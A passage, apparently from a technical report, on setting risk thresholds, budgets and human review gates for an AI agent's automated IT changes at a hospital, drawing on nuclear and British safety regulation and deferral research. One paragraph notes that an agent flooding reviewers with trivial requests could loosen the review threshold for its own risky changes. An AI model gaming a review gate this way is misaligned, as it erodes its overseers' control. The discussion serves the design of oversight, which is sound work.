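A change has to pass on both measures. If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴, they would together average one core damage accident a century. A change at the top of region III raises one plant's frequency by a hundredth of 10⁻⁴. If there are signs that a plant's total frequency is well above 10⁻⁴, the NRC expects the operator to look for ways to reduce it, even when the change falls in region III.

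The boundaries are deliberately vague. The NRC calls the figures "indicative" and examines a request more closely as its result approaches a boundary. An operator whose result is just past a boundary can argue that the model overestimated the risk or that the change has benefits not included in the model.

The part of the guide that matters most for automation is an exception covering operators who have permission to approve certain changes themselves. If the calculated risk exceeds the guidelines, these operators may not treat them as met, and must either drop the change or take it to the NRC. A limit can be approximate only if someone competent will review the cases near it. A gate that lets changes through unattended is a self-approval process, so it should not let through any change that exceeds the limit, even slightly.

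### Why the number does not decide alone

Limiting the size of the increase is only one of the guide's five principles. A change should also comply with existing regulations (unless the operator is requesting an exemption), preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, and come with a plan to monitor its effects. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause a disaster.

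The NRC uses the other principles mainly because a risk model can only include failures that somebody has thought of. Suppose a hospital wants to retire a backup server. If the main server rarely fails, the calculated increase in risk may be tiny. But the backup is there partly for failures that nobody foresaw, and the calculation leaves those out. The NRC chose to allow only small increases in risk rather than let operators remove any protection that wasn't strictly needed. It cited uncertainty and the safety issues still emerging in a mature industry.

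Regulatory Guide 1.174 also separates three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the inputs to the model, such as how often a valve sticks. Model uncertainty concerns how the model represents things such as operators' behaviour in an emergency. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. The NRC's example is the influence of an organisation's performance on safety, which analysts cannot yet explicitly include in the calculation.

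For parameters, the NRC compares the average of the probability curve with the guidelines, as Kaplan and Garrick's approach would suggest. This average must be calculated carefully when several parts share the same unknown failure rate. The novel laptop patch, for example, has an average chance of failure of 0.1%, made up of a 1% chance of a clash that would affect 10% of machines. If one laptop is kept as a spare for another, the chance that both fail is 1% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying 0.1% by 0.1% would give 1 in 1,000,000, which is a hundred times too low and makes the spare seem to give much more protection than it does, because it ignores that both failures depend on whether the patch causes a clash.

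Using an average does not address the other two kinds of uncertainty. For these, the operator should show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly alter the result, which usually means that the change stays in the same region. An alternative is reasonable only if specialists broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as the original assumption's.

A tier's risk limit also determines how much uncertainty it can tolerate. Suppose a hospital's patch has an estimated 0.03% chance of failing if the test laptops resemble those on the wards, and 0.3% if they don't. If the limit lies between the two figures and nobody knows which assumption is right, the patch should go to a reviewer. The hospital could also limit the patch to laptops that match the ones it tested, just as the operator of a nuclear plant can redesign a change to avoid whatever the risk model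 leaves out.

The NRC accepts introducing a change quickly and broadly when uncertainty is low but expects a slower, phased introduction when it is higher, particularly for changes that could make many parts of a plant fail from a common cause.

### Small increases that add up

A change that adds just under 10⁻⁶ to core damage frequency is "very small". Fifty such changes could raise a plant's core damage frequency from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to nearly 10⁻⁴, the NRC's benchmark, even though each one passed easily. The NRC therefore asks operators to track the combined effect of their changes. The risk model for a new request should include earlier changes, and the operator must separately list any it does not yet include.

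Adding up changes also lets an operator offset a harmful change with a beneficial one so that the total looks acceptable. The NRC permits combined requests but restricts these offsets. For instance, an operator should not accept more risk from a fairly likely event, such as a leaking steam generator tube, in exchange for less risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. The estimated changes in risk may cancel out, but the earthquake estimate is probably much less reliable.

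An agent that proposed a risky firewall change alongside a batch of useful security patches would present the same problem. The simplest approach is to count risk increases in full and give no credit for reductions, at least until the organisation can measure reductions equally well.

### How the nuclear rules are changing in 2026

In 1999 commenters asked the NRC to let operators use the figures in Regulatory Guide 1.174 to show that an increase was "minimal" under 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC declined because it had developed the figures for changes that its own staff would review, and because the guide and the rule dealt with different sets of accidents.

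The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would allow something similar. An operator could use calculated core damage and large early release frequencies to show that an increase was minimal. This would be optional and would apply only to the criteria on accident frequency and equipment malfunction, leaving the other six in place. The operator would need a risk model that fully covers the proposed change and that the NRC has accepted in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve defence in depth and safety margins.

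A second proposal would loosen the criterion about methods. Operators could change some methods of analysis without prior approval if the NRC had approved their programme for checking such methods. The NRC would then judge how an operator tests its models instead of reviewing each new model.

*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported on the proposal on 2 July. The proposal had not taken effect by late October. According to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026), the NRC completed a rule late that month on the use of government test data in licence applications, its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order behind both rules.

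The proposal would make nuclear regulation more like an automated gate, because whether anyone else reviews a change would depend partly on a number calculated by the party that wants it. The requirement for a previously accepted model is therefore essential. A hospital could adopt the same condition by letting its gate use only risk estimators that someone outside the agent's team has tested and approved.

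Regulatory Guide 1.261, a separate document that the NRC announced in the Federal Register on 11 June 2026, is already in force. It covers new reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water and whose safety case relies more heavily on probabilistic risk assessment. The criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 may not suit these plants, so the guide endorses NEI's alternative criteria, with some clarifications. Operators still have to request an exemption from the ordinary rule to use them. The NRC staff's 2025 draft, *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation*, warned that operators would also need other controls, such as a programme to keep equipment reliable. The new guide suggests that change criteria have to match the analysis that originally justified the system. If a hospital justified its pump server by testing particular configurations, a general "patch risk" score is a poor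 test of whether that justification still holds.

The pace of the nuclear model is the hardest part to apply to automated changes. Engineers at a plant write an evaluation for each change, and the NRC may receive the summaries only every two years. In that time, the hospital's agent would propose 48,000 changes. Automated changes therefore need limits that a program can check immediately and reports that arrive within days.

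### Britain's limits on total risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, considers the total risk to a person rather than the increase from one change. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a yearly risk of death is normally unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Below about 1 in 1,000,000, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for both groups.

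A risk between these levels is tolerable only if the organisation has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The HSE also proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Disasters need this separate limit because a limit on individual risk does not distinguish between people dying separately and dying together.

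People tend to ignore risks that fall below a simple threshold, and the British approach corrects this. If an automatic rollback would cost the hospital $1 a patch and prevent $5 of expected losses, the hospital should install it even if its patches are already within the limit. Under a milder version of this idea in Regulatory Guide 1.174, when a change comes close to the guidelines, the operator should discuss whether the change could achieve the same purpose with less added risk.

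But "grossly disproportionate" is too vague for a gate to apply. It works better as an instruction to the people who design the gate and review its limits, while the gate enforces a fixed number.

### Who should set the tolerance

The HSE's stricter limit for the public reflects a difference in consent. Workers know something about the dangers of their job and are paid to do it, while a factory's neighbours may gain nothing from it. The hospital's patients are in a similar position to those neighbours, while the IT department gains from every skipped review.

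Nuclear regulation mostly separates calculating the risk of a change from deciding how much risk is acceptable. An operator calculates the risk because it knows the plant. The NRC decides how much is acceptable, through rules on which the public can comment. The case for letting the department set the limits is reasonable, but it conflates these two jobs. The department knows the systems best, and patients cannot vote on every patch. Patients might also demand zero risk, which is impossible because leaving the pump server unpatched exposes it to attackers.

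The hospital can divide the work in the same way. Its IT director could set the tolerance for test servers and office laptops, within an overall budget from the board, because the group itself bears nearly all the consequences of those failures. Firewall errors can expose patients' records, so someone responsible for protecting those records should have to agree to the tolerance for that tier. A patient safety committee that includes clinicians and patients' representatives should set the tolerance for the pump server, subject to any legal requirements. Canada's directive on automated decisions similarly reserves approval of the highest-impact systems for the Treasury Board.

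A few representatives cannot consent on behalf of every patient, which is a good reason to publish the tolerance and to limit the risk to any one person as well as the average. If only the average were limited, a committee could approve a low average risk across all patients while those on one ward, with the oldest pumps, faced most of the risk.

### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

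A figure such as 10⁻⁶ per year may suggest knowledge that does not exist, because nobody has observed a reactor for a million years. The NRC's own staff (1997) raised a similar concern about draft guidelines, warning that they and the operators would spend significant effort on changes in risk "so small that they cannot be meaningfully estimated". People can also manipulate the estimate, since someone who needs a result below 10⁻⁶ can usually find an assumption that produces one.

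The label "low risk" is at least as uncertain as an estimate of "about 0.04%", and two managers can agree on it while meaning figures a hundred times apart. No one can add up fifty "low" risks to check whether the total is still low. People are also more likely to notice an error in a number than in a label.

The objection does hold for very small numbers. A tolerance is most useful where ordinary records could show that the organisation is exceeding it. For events expected once in thousands of years, records cannot show this, so the number can be no better than the model behind it. The nuclear industry has spent decades building and reviewing such models, and the NRC still does not base decisions on the result alone. An organisation without a comparable model should use a rule for its most serious changes, such as "a person approves every one". For other changes, one significant figure is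 usually enough, since the loss per failure is itself a rough estimate.

### A risk budget for the hospital

The hospital group's board decides that unattended changes may cost an average of $10,000 a month in failures. For comparison, reviewing every change in tiers A and B would cost $76,000. It allots $2,000 of this risk budget to tier A and $8,000 to tier B, and to begin with it allots nothing to tiers C and D. The highest average failure rate that each budget can support is

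r = B / (n × h)

where B is the monthly budget, n the number of changes a month, and h the loss from one failure.

| Tier | Budget a month | Changes × loss per failure | Highest average failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (test-server restarts) | $2,000 | 900 × $500 | 0.44% | 4 a month |
| B (laptop patches) | $8,000 | 1,000 × $20,000 | 0.04% | 0.4 a month, or about 5 a year |

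The hospital can check both rates using its ordinary records. If restarts fail ten times a month, it will soon know that tier A is over budget. Checking tier B takes about a year, because a single laptop failure costs two and a half times the monthly allowance. About one month in three will have at least one failure even if the true rate is exactly 0.04% and the failures are independent. The board should therefore judge tier B against a yearly figure of $96,000.

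These rates are averages for a whole tier, so using them as limits on each change would not guarantee that the hospital stays within its budget. Suppose the gate lets through any laptop patch with an estimated failure chance of up to 0.1%. If 950 of the month's patches have a 0.01% chance of failure and 50 have a 0.1% chance, the expected loss is $2,900. If all 1,000 have a 0.1% chance, the expected loss is $20,000, even though every patch is within the limit. A stricter limit of 0.04% would keep the expected loss from 1,000 patches within $8,000, but if the agent proposed 3,000 a month, the expected loss could reach $24,000.

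To limit the total, the gate has to keep a running sum of each unattended change's estimated chance of failure multiplied by the loss if it fails. When the next patch would take tier B's sum above $8,000, that patch goes to a reviewer. The hospital might reserve part of the budget for urgent security patches so that routine ones early in the month do not use it all. It still needs a limit on each change, which depends partly on the cost of a review, because otherwise one risky patch could use up the month's budget.

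Keeping average losses within a budget also does little to limit losses in the worst month. The novel patch, applied to all 1,000 laptops at once, could still cost about $2 million. The rule that keeps tier B to fewer than fifty unconfirmed patches reduces this risk. If the hospital patches 49 laptops first and the clash exists, about five will fail, at a cost of about $98,000, and the hospital can stop. As long as the failures show up before the next group starts, the expected loss falls from $20,000 to about $1,000. Patching in groups helps much less with the familiar patch, because its occasional failures have no shared cause that the first group could reveal.

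Budgets stop being useful at Tier C. To keep the expected loss from 90 firewall changes a month to $1,000 a month, no more than about 1 in 90,000 changes could fail. That is one failure in 83 years, so the hospital will never have enough records to show that it is meeting that rate.

A budget in dollars is the wrong measure for the pump server because a bad patch could kill someone. If the patient safety committee applied the HSE's figure of 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance that a pump patch kills anybody, each of the year's 120 patches could carry a chance of death of no more than 1 in 1.2 million. This is stricter than the HSE's own use of the figure, which concerns the risk to one individual. The hospital would need 10,000 years to make 1.2 million patches. The committee has no model that could show that a patch meets this limit, so it requires a person to approve every patch. Reviewing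 everything in tiers C and D costs $4,000 a month, a twentieth of the cost of reviewing all 2,000 changes.

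## Deriving the threshold from the costs of error and review

A monthly budget caps the total a tier may lose, while the risk threshold determines which changes are worth reviewing. The threshold comes from comparing the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### The basic rule

Suppose a change has a probability p of going wrong and costs L if it does. A review costs c, and the reviewer catches a share r of the bad changes. Assume for now that a bad change does no harm if caught, and that the reviewer never blocks a good one.

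If the change runs without review, the expected cost is pL. If a person reviews it first, the organisation pays c whatever happens, and it still bears the loss when a bad change gets past the reviewer, which has a chance of p(1 − r). Skipping the review is therefore cheaper when

pL < c + p(1 − r)L

Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves prL < c, where prL is the average loss that the review prevents. Dividing by rL gives the threshold:

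p < c / (rL)

The rule comes from work on pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that may decline to classify an input rather than risk an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version. If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs c, the system should answer only when the likelier class has a probability above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it should answer whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both exceed 0.8. Similarly, a rough estimate is enough for a gate when a change is far from the threshold, but the running total behind the budget still requires a reasonably accurate estimate for every change.

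*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the matching result: an AI agent with accurate probability estimates should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L. This is the case r = 1, where the person who takes over never errs. Research on learning to defer, which later papers trace to *Predict Responsibly* (2017), drops that assumption. It accounts for how well the person would handle each case, and often trains the predictor together with the rule for handing cases over. The r in the formula accounts for the person's performance more crudely, with one catch rate for a whole tier.

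### Thresholds for the hospital

The table below shows the hospital's thresholds when a review costs $40. The hospital's figures are invented, but the 13.6% catch rate in the last column was measured.

| Tier | Loss per failure | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer catches half | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (test-server restarts) | $500 | 8% | 16% | 59% |
| B (laptop patches) | $20,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
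| C (firewall changes) | $1,000,000 | 0.004% | 0.008% | 0.03% |

A laptop patch with a 0.1% chance of failure has an expected loss of $20, so even a perfect review isn't worth its $40 cost. At a 0.3% chance, the expected loss is $60, so a perfect review is worth buying. Tier D has no row because nobody has assigned a dollar value to its harm.

These figures should change when the losses change. If office laptops began to hold patient records and a failure cost $200,000, tier B's threshold would fall to 0.02%. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust the threshold as the stakes rise.

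The loss can also depend on which way a change goes wrong. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assumed, for illustration, that missing a warm day is as bad as paying for 100 expert reviews, and that a false alarm is as bad as paying for three. An expert should therefore check a prediction of "safe" if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a prediction of "too warm" only if that chance exceeds 33%. Firewall rules have a similar asymmetry. If wrongly blocking office traffic cost the hospital $10,000 and wrongly admitting it cost $1,000,000, the thresholds would be 0.4% and 0.004%, which is a good reason to list rules that block traffic separately from rules that admit it.

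The gate should do this calculation, because AI models left to judge when to ask for help apply very different thresholds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, along with the accuracy of a simple prediction rule in similar cases, and asked whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, escalated half the time when it was about 91%. The researchers then scored the models as if an error cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold. GPT-5-mini chose the option with the lower expected cost in 65% of cases, and in 87% once the researchers stated the cost ratio and allowed it more reasoning. Newer models may well do better, but there is little reason to have a language model do a division that the gate can do exactly.

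### What a review costs and what it catches

The cost of a review, c, should include both the reviewer's time and the cost of wrongly stopping good changes. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates review cost for content moderation by multiplying reviewers' time by their pay, which leaves out the second part. If the hospital's reviewer blocked 5% of good laptop patches, and each block caused $100 of extra work, c would be about $45 and the threshold would be 0.225%.

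The catch rate is easier to overstate. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove that a reviewer's knowledge has value only if it could change what the organisation does. They compared an AI classifier with five radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. When the two kinds of error were weighted equally, the opinions that added more information also tended to be more valuable to the decision. They then changed the weights so that treatment made sense only above a probability of 5/6. Among the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, about 97% of the radiologists' opinions now had no estimated value, because they would not have changed the decision. For the hospital, r should therefore count only the bad changes that a reviewer stops, and exclude those that an engineer notices look odd but approves anyway.

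The formula also assumes that the reviewer inspects the change and leaves the work to the agent. If the reviewer takes over the job, a different formula applies. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses an AI agent that can pass a task to a stronger model, which fails with probability e. Ignoring the cost of the work already under way, passing the task on is worthwhile only when p > e + c/L. If the hospital's engineers made mistakes in 0.1% of the laptop patches they installed by hand, the threshold would be 0.1% + 0.2% = 0.3%. If their error rate were higher than the agent's, handing over would add to the failures. In the river study, Yu and colleagues calculated that experts had to be right on about 93% of the cases they received, or the final decisions would be less accurate than the model's alone.

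### A weak reviewer does not make a change safe

If a reviewer catches 13.6% of bad patches, tier B's threshold rises to about 1.5%, more than seven times the threshold for a perfect reviewer. A patch with a 1.2% chance of failure falls below this threshold but still has an expected loss of $240, so it isn't necessarily safe. Reviewing it would cost $40 and prevent only about $33 of that loss, which makes the review poor value, but applying the patch without review may not be worthwhile either.

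Whether to make the change at all depends on its benefit, b. An unattended change is worth making only if pL < b, so the gate should apply two limits:

p < c / (rL) and p < b / L

Suppose patching one laptop is worth $50, which gives b/L = 0.25%. With a perfect reviewer, the cost of review sets the tighter limit, 0.2%. With a reviewer who catches half, that limit rises to 0.4%, so the patch's benefit sets the tighter one. The patch with a 1.2% risk may not run unattended in either case. A perfect reviewer could still make it worthwhile by removing a $240 risk for $40. With the weak reviewer, the review and the remaining risk would together cost about $247, so the hospital should drop the patch, test it further or find a better reviewer. A worse reviewer is a reason to attempt fewer risky changes, even though the formula for skipping review seems to allow more of them.

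### The cost of delay

The benefit of a security patch is mostly the break-in that it prevents, and this benefit shrinks while the patch waits. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, treated the choice as a balance of two risks. An administrator should install a patch as soon as

(chance the patch is bad × cost of recovery) + cost of installing ≤ chance of a breach × cost of a breach

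Waiting lowers the left side, because other people install the patch and discover its faults, but it also raises the right side, because attackers learn to exploit the flaw. In records from 1999 to 2001, Beattie and colleagues found that vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of 112 patches. Half of those problems came to light within about 17 days. They advised waiting either 10 or 30 days before patching.

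That advice now works poorly for flaws that attackers want to exploit. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average time to exploitation was 63 days in 2018. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates it at minus seven days, meaning attacks typically begin before the patch exists. But the average covers only flaws that attackers exploit, and many others can wait. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to set the urgency of each patch by four factors: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets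 all four criteria. At one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into that group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

The cost of delay therefore belongs to the individual patch. If d is the expected cost of waiting for a review, the threshold becomes

p < (c + d) / (rL)

Suppose an unpatched flaw gives attackers a 1-in-50,000 chance each day of causing a breach that costs $1,000,000, so each day of waiting has an expected cost of $20. A two-day queue adds $40 to the cost of review and doubles tier B's threshold from 0.2% to 0.4%. A same-day review adds much less and is seldom what delays patches. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting.

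Each change sent to a reviewer delays the ones behind it, so the cost of a further review is higher when the queue is long. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in its analysis of a language model that can pass questions to busy experts. The best policy compares the expected cost of an error with the cost of a review plus the extra waiting it causes, so the threshold changes with the backlog. If the experts' queue is full, the model must answer by itself.

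A gate should not copy this without limits, although it is sensible for a question-answering service. An agent that floods the reviewers with trivial requests would loosen the threshold for its own risky ones, even if nobody intended it. It seems safer to allow a small, capped adjustment in the lower tiers and none in the upper ones, and to make changes wait when the queue is full. If urgent patches keep waiting too long, the hospital needs more reviewers.

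### Fitting the threshold to the budget

The threshold determines whether reviewing a given change is worth the cost. It does not limit total expected losses, so the gate still needs the running total to keep tier B within $8,000 a month.

On its own, however, the running total would waste some of the reviewers' time. Suppose the patches' risks are spread evenly between zero and 0.2%. The average patch uses $20 of the budget, so the first 400 would exhaust it. A perfect reviewer would then check the other 600, however safe they were, at a cost of $24,000. If the hospital instead lowered the threshold to about 0.126%, roughly 630 patches could run unattended for the same expected loss, and reviewing the 370 riskiest would cost about $14,800. Lowering the threshold this far is equivalent to counting each dollar of expected loss as about $1.60.

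So c/(rL) is best treated as an upper limit on the threshold. The hospital can lower the threshold until a typical month fits the budget, and keep the running total as a backstop for unusual months. Yu and colleagues prove that when only a fixed number of reviews is possible, reviewing the changes with the largest expected saving, prL − c, saves the most, and that each additional review saves no more than the one before.

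The 0.004% threshold would let some firewall changes through without review, but the board has given tier C a budget of zero, which overrides the formula. A person therefore reviews all 90 changes each month. This is probably wise, because the hospital would need decades of records to confirm such a low failure rate.

### Testing the upper end of the estimate

The limits so far use a single estimate of p, however uncertain it is. The gate can apply the uncertainty tolerance by also comparing the upper end of the estimate's interval with c/(rL). Under tier B's threshold of 0.2%, it then makes different decisions about three laptop patches that each have an estimated 0.1% chance of failure.

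| Record of this type of patch | Estimate | Upper end of 95% interval | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 failures in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.18% | Proceed |
| 2 failures in 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.36% | Wait for approval |
| No history, only an engineer's opinion | 0.1% | 100% | Wait for approval |

The interval has to be calculated from records. A 95% interval based on the engineer's beliefs about the novel patch would run from zero to zero, because it would leave out the 1% chance of a clash that matters, and the patch would pass. An empty record doesn't rule out any failure rate, so the upper end of the interval is 100%.

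The budget is based on average losses, so the running total should use the estimates themselves, because adding up a thousand upper ends would greatly overstate the likely loss. For the same reason, the hospital can compare the estimate with its lowered threshold of 0.126%, and the upper end with 0.2%. The familiar patch passes both tests.

Besides reducing the risk of repeating one mistake on many machines, this pessimism helps the system correct overestimates of the model's accuracy. In the system that Saketos and colleagues studied, nobody learns whether the model's answer was right unless an expert sees the question. If a few lucky results make one type of question look easy, the system stops sending it to the experts and never collects the evidence that would correct the error. An estimate that is too low gets corrected because the system keeps sending those questions for review. Their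 method therefore acts on the low end of the plausible range for the model's accuracy. They prove that the total loss incurred while learning grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks over time. The problem is milder for the hospital's laptops, since users soon complain when one crashes. The upper-end test matters more for firewall rules, because a rule that admits too much traffic may prompt no complaints.

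Chow's rule also loses its guarantee when the probabilities contain errors, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed for image classification. The problem is worse at very low thresholds. On the river data, Yu and colleagues' risk estimator ranked likely errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did, yet its reviews and errors together came to 0.567 review-equivalents a day, compared with 0.416 for the simpler rule based on confidence. The estimator was trained on only 1,195 cases but had to separate risks above 1% from those below, and it sent 44% of days to an expert, compared with 31% under the simpler rule.

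Too much caution raises the cost of review. Yu and colleagues' system assumes at least a 50% risk of error whenever conditions differ too much from its training data. At ten new river stations, this sent every case to review. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. An organisation can adjust its caution by choosing the confidence level of the interval, perhaps 80% for test servers, 95% for laptops and 99% for anything costlier.

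### Where expected cost fails

The formula works when losses can be measured in money and average out over many changes, but an irreversible loss may not meet either condition. Suppose the agent wants to delete an old archive to save $200 of storage. Keeping the archive for another month costs little and leaves time to discover that somebody needs it. Deleting it now removes that option. The hospital could in principle add the value of the lost option to L, but to estimate that value it would have to know what the archive might be needed for.

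Rare, enormous losses cause a different problem, because the average loss depends on cases nobody has seen. If most firewall errors cost $1 million, but one in 1,000 exposes every patient's records and costs $500 million, the average loss is about $1.5 million and the threshold, with a perfect reviewer, is 0.0027%. If the proportion is one in 100, the average is about $6 million and the threshold is 0.0007%. The hospital will never have enough firewall errors to tell which proportion is right. Averages also mean less to an organisation that might not survive the loss. A 1-in-20-million chance of losing $500 million has an expected cost of $25, which is less than the cost of a review, but a bankrupt hospital group cannot make up the loss over later months.

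Applying the formula to deaths requires putting a price on a life. If the patient safety committee valued a life at $10 million, the threshold for a pump patch would be $40 / $10,000,000, or 1 in 250,000. This is almost five times looser than the limit of 1 in 1.2 million that the committee could derive from Britain's figure for public risk. The usual argument for pricing lives has little force here. It holds that refusing to name a figure does not avoid the trade-off, since money spent on reviews could save lives elsewhere. That is a serious argument when safety is expensive, but reviewing all ten pump patches costs $400 a month, and the hospital would keep the savings while the patients bore the risk.

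One alternative is a fixed prohibition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule requiring an agent to escalate if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what it may spend alone. Any one condition is enough, so an agent must escalate an irreversible action however confident it is. That requirement needs no estimate of likelihood, so nobody can adjust the estimate to get past it, and a gate can check it instantly. But the categories are so broad that the guide counts sending an email as irreversible, and a hospital that required approval for every email would soon have reviewers who approved without reading. A prohibition can also hide the danger of doing nothing.

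Worst-case rules ignore likelihood as well, but compare the options. The simplest picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is attractive when nobody can defend a probability. It doesn't help if every option has a terrible worst outcome. On the pump server, a bad patch could kill a patient, and so could an attacker who exploits the missing patch. The answer may then depend on how bad an outcome people can imagine for each option. A better version compares regrets, meaning how much worse each choice could turn out than the best alternative. Running a bad pump patch unattended could kill a patient whom a reviewer would have saved, whereas reviewing a good one wastes $40 and some time. Review is clearly better unless the delay itself could kill. Worst-case reasoning also works well as a cap. The rule against fifty or more unconfirmed laptop patches in tier B keeps the credible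 loss under $1,000,000 whatever the estimated chance of failure.

For tier D, the fixed rule is the best of these: a person approves every patch, regardless of the agent's estimates. The category is narrow, reviews are cheap, and the danger of leaving the server unpatched is a reason to have a reviewer on call. The reviewer still has to weigh the risk of the patch against the risk of waiting, so expected cost still matters. It also helps determine how thorough the review should be, since a review is worth up to prL. Even if a life is valued at only $10 million, a perfect review of a patch with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing someone is worth $1,000, enough to pay for a trial on a spare pump as well as a second person to check the patch.

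## Estimating the risk of each change and how far to trust the estimate

A threshold such as 0.2% is useful only if the gate has a probability to compare with it. The simplest way to estimate that probability is from the record of similar changes, which is where the 0.1% estimate for the familiar laptop patch came from. But this method gives every patch of one type the same estimate, so it cannot identify the dangerous ones. An organisation with enough past incidents can train a model to identify them.

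### Models trained on past incidents

The best-documented example is Meta's Diff Risk Score, which ranks proposed code changes ("diffs" at Meta) by how likely they are to cause a serious incident. Meta built it for periods such as the holiday shopping season, when it used to freeze much of its code to avoid outages.

Before Meta had a risk model, experts listed the parts of the code they considered most important, and changes to those parts needed a justification or were blocked. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, tested the lists on past changes. The lists would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents, while a statistical model that held back the same number would have caught 60.8%. When Meta used the model over a winter holiday period, it held back 16% of changes. Engineers released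 42% more changes than in the previous year's holiday period, and there were 52% fewer incidents. There was no control group, so other improvements at Meta may explain part of the drop in incidents.

Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, compared several models on about 181,000 changes from July to October 2023, 305 of which had caused serious incidents. They trained the models only on earlier changes, because a model in use can't be trained on future incidents. The model then in use was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, with about a dozen inputs such as the number of files changed and the author's experience. Holding back the 5%, 10% or 50% of changes it ranked riskiest would have caught 18.7%, 27.9% or 84.6% of the incidents, respectively.

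A language model that Meta trained on its own code changes and then on past incidents did better, catching 26.2%, 42.3% and 88.5%. Unlike the regression's input, its input included the change itself, so it could distinguish a new comment from new code. Without the training on incidents, the same model did worse than the regression at all three levels, so training on code alone was apparently not enough to predict which changes would cause outages.

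"Caught" here means only that the gate would have held the change back. Whether that prevents the incident depends on the reviewer's catch rate, r.

Meta's risk tools have changed since these results. By August 2025, the company had 19 uses for them and was building models for configuration changes, the kind that caused the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages. A 2026 version uses a much larger language model, Llama 3 70B. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) used it to highlight the parts of a change that most influenced the score. In 54% of cases, the top two blocks of code included the lines that experts blamed for an outage, and engineers had to read only 26% of the changed lines on average.

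*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) also describes a randomised trial at Meta on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. In the treatment arm, Meta assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to proceed without the extra reviewer's approval. The share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk cut-off rose by 9.56%. The trial measured success by the risk score, which a revision can lower without making the change safer. A fall in incidents would have been more convincing evidence.

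### From a ranking to a probability

Meta usually states its limits as percentiles. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval pipeline in which a limit of "P20" means that only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores qualify. A percentile limit fixes the reviewers' workload in advance, but it doesn't give the probability that a change will cause an incident. The incident rates below are derived from figures that Abreu and colleagues reported.

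| Position in the ranking | Changes | Incident rate, regression | Incident rate, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 9,053 | 0.63% | 0.88% |
| Next 5% | 9,053 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Next 40% | 72,421 | 0.24% | 0.19% |
| Safest 50% | 90,526 | 0.05% | 0.04% |

Even in the riskiest group, fewer than 1 in 100 changes caused an incident, so a change at the 95th percentile is nowhere near 95% likely to cause one. Percentiles also hide any general rise in risk. If all of an agent's changes became ten times as dangerous and the organisation recalculated the ranking on recent changes, P50 would still let half of them through.

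The raw score isn't a probability either. Incidents were so rare that Abreu and colleagues resampled the training data until one example in six was an incident, compared with about one in 600 in reality. This helps a model learn what incidents look like but inflates its scores. If resampling is the only distortion, a standard formula removes it:

true odds = score odds × (real odds of an incident / odds in the training data)

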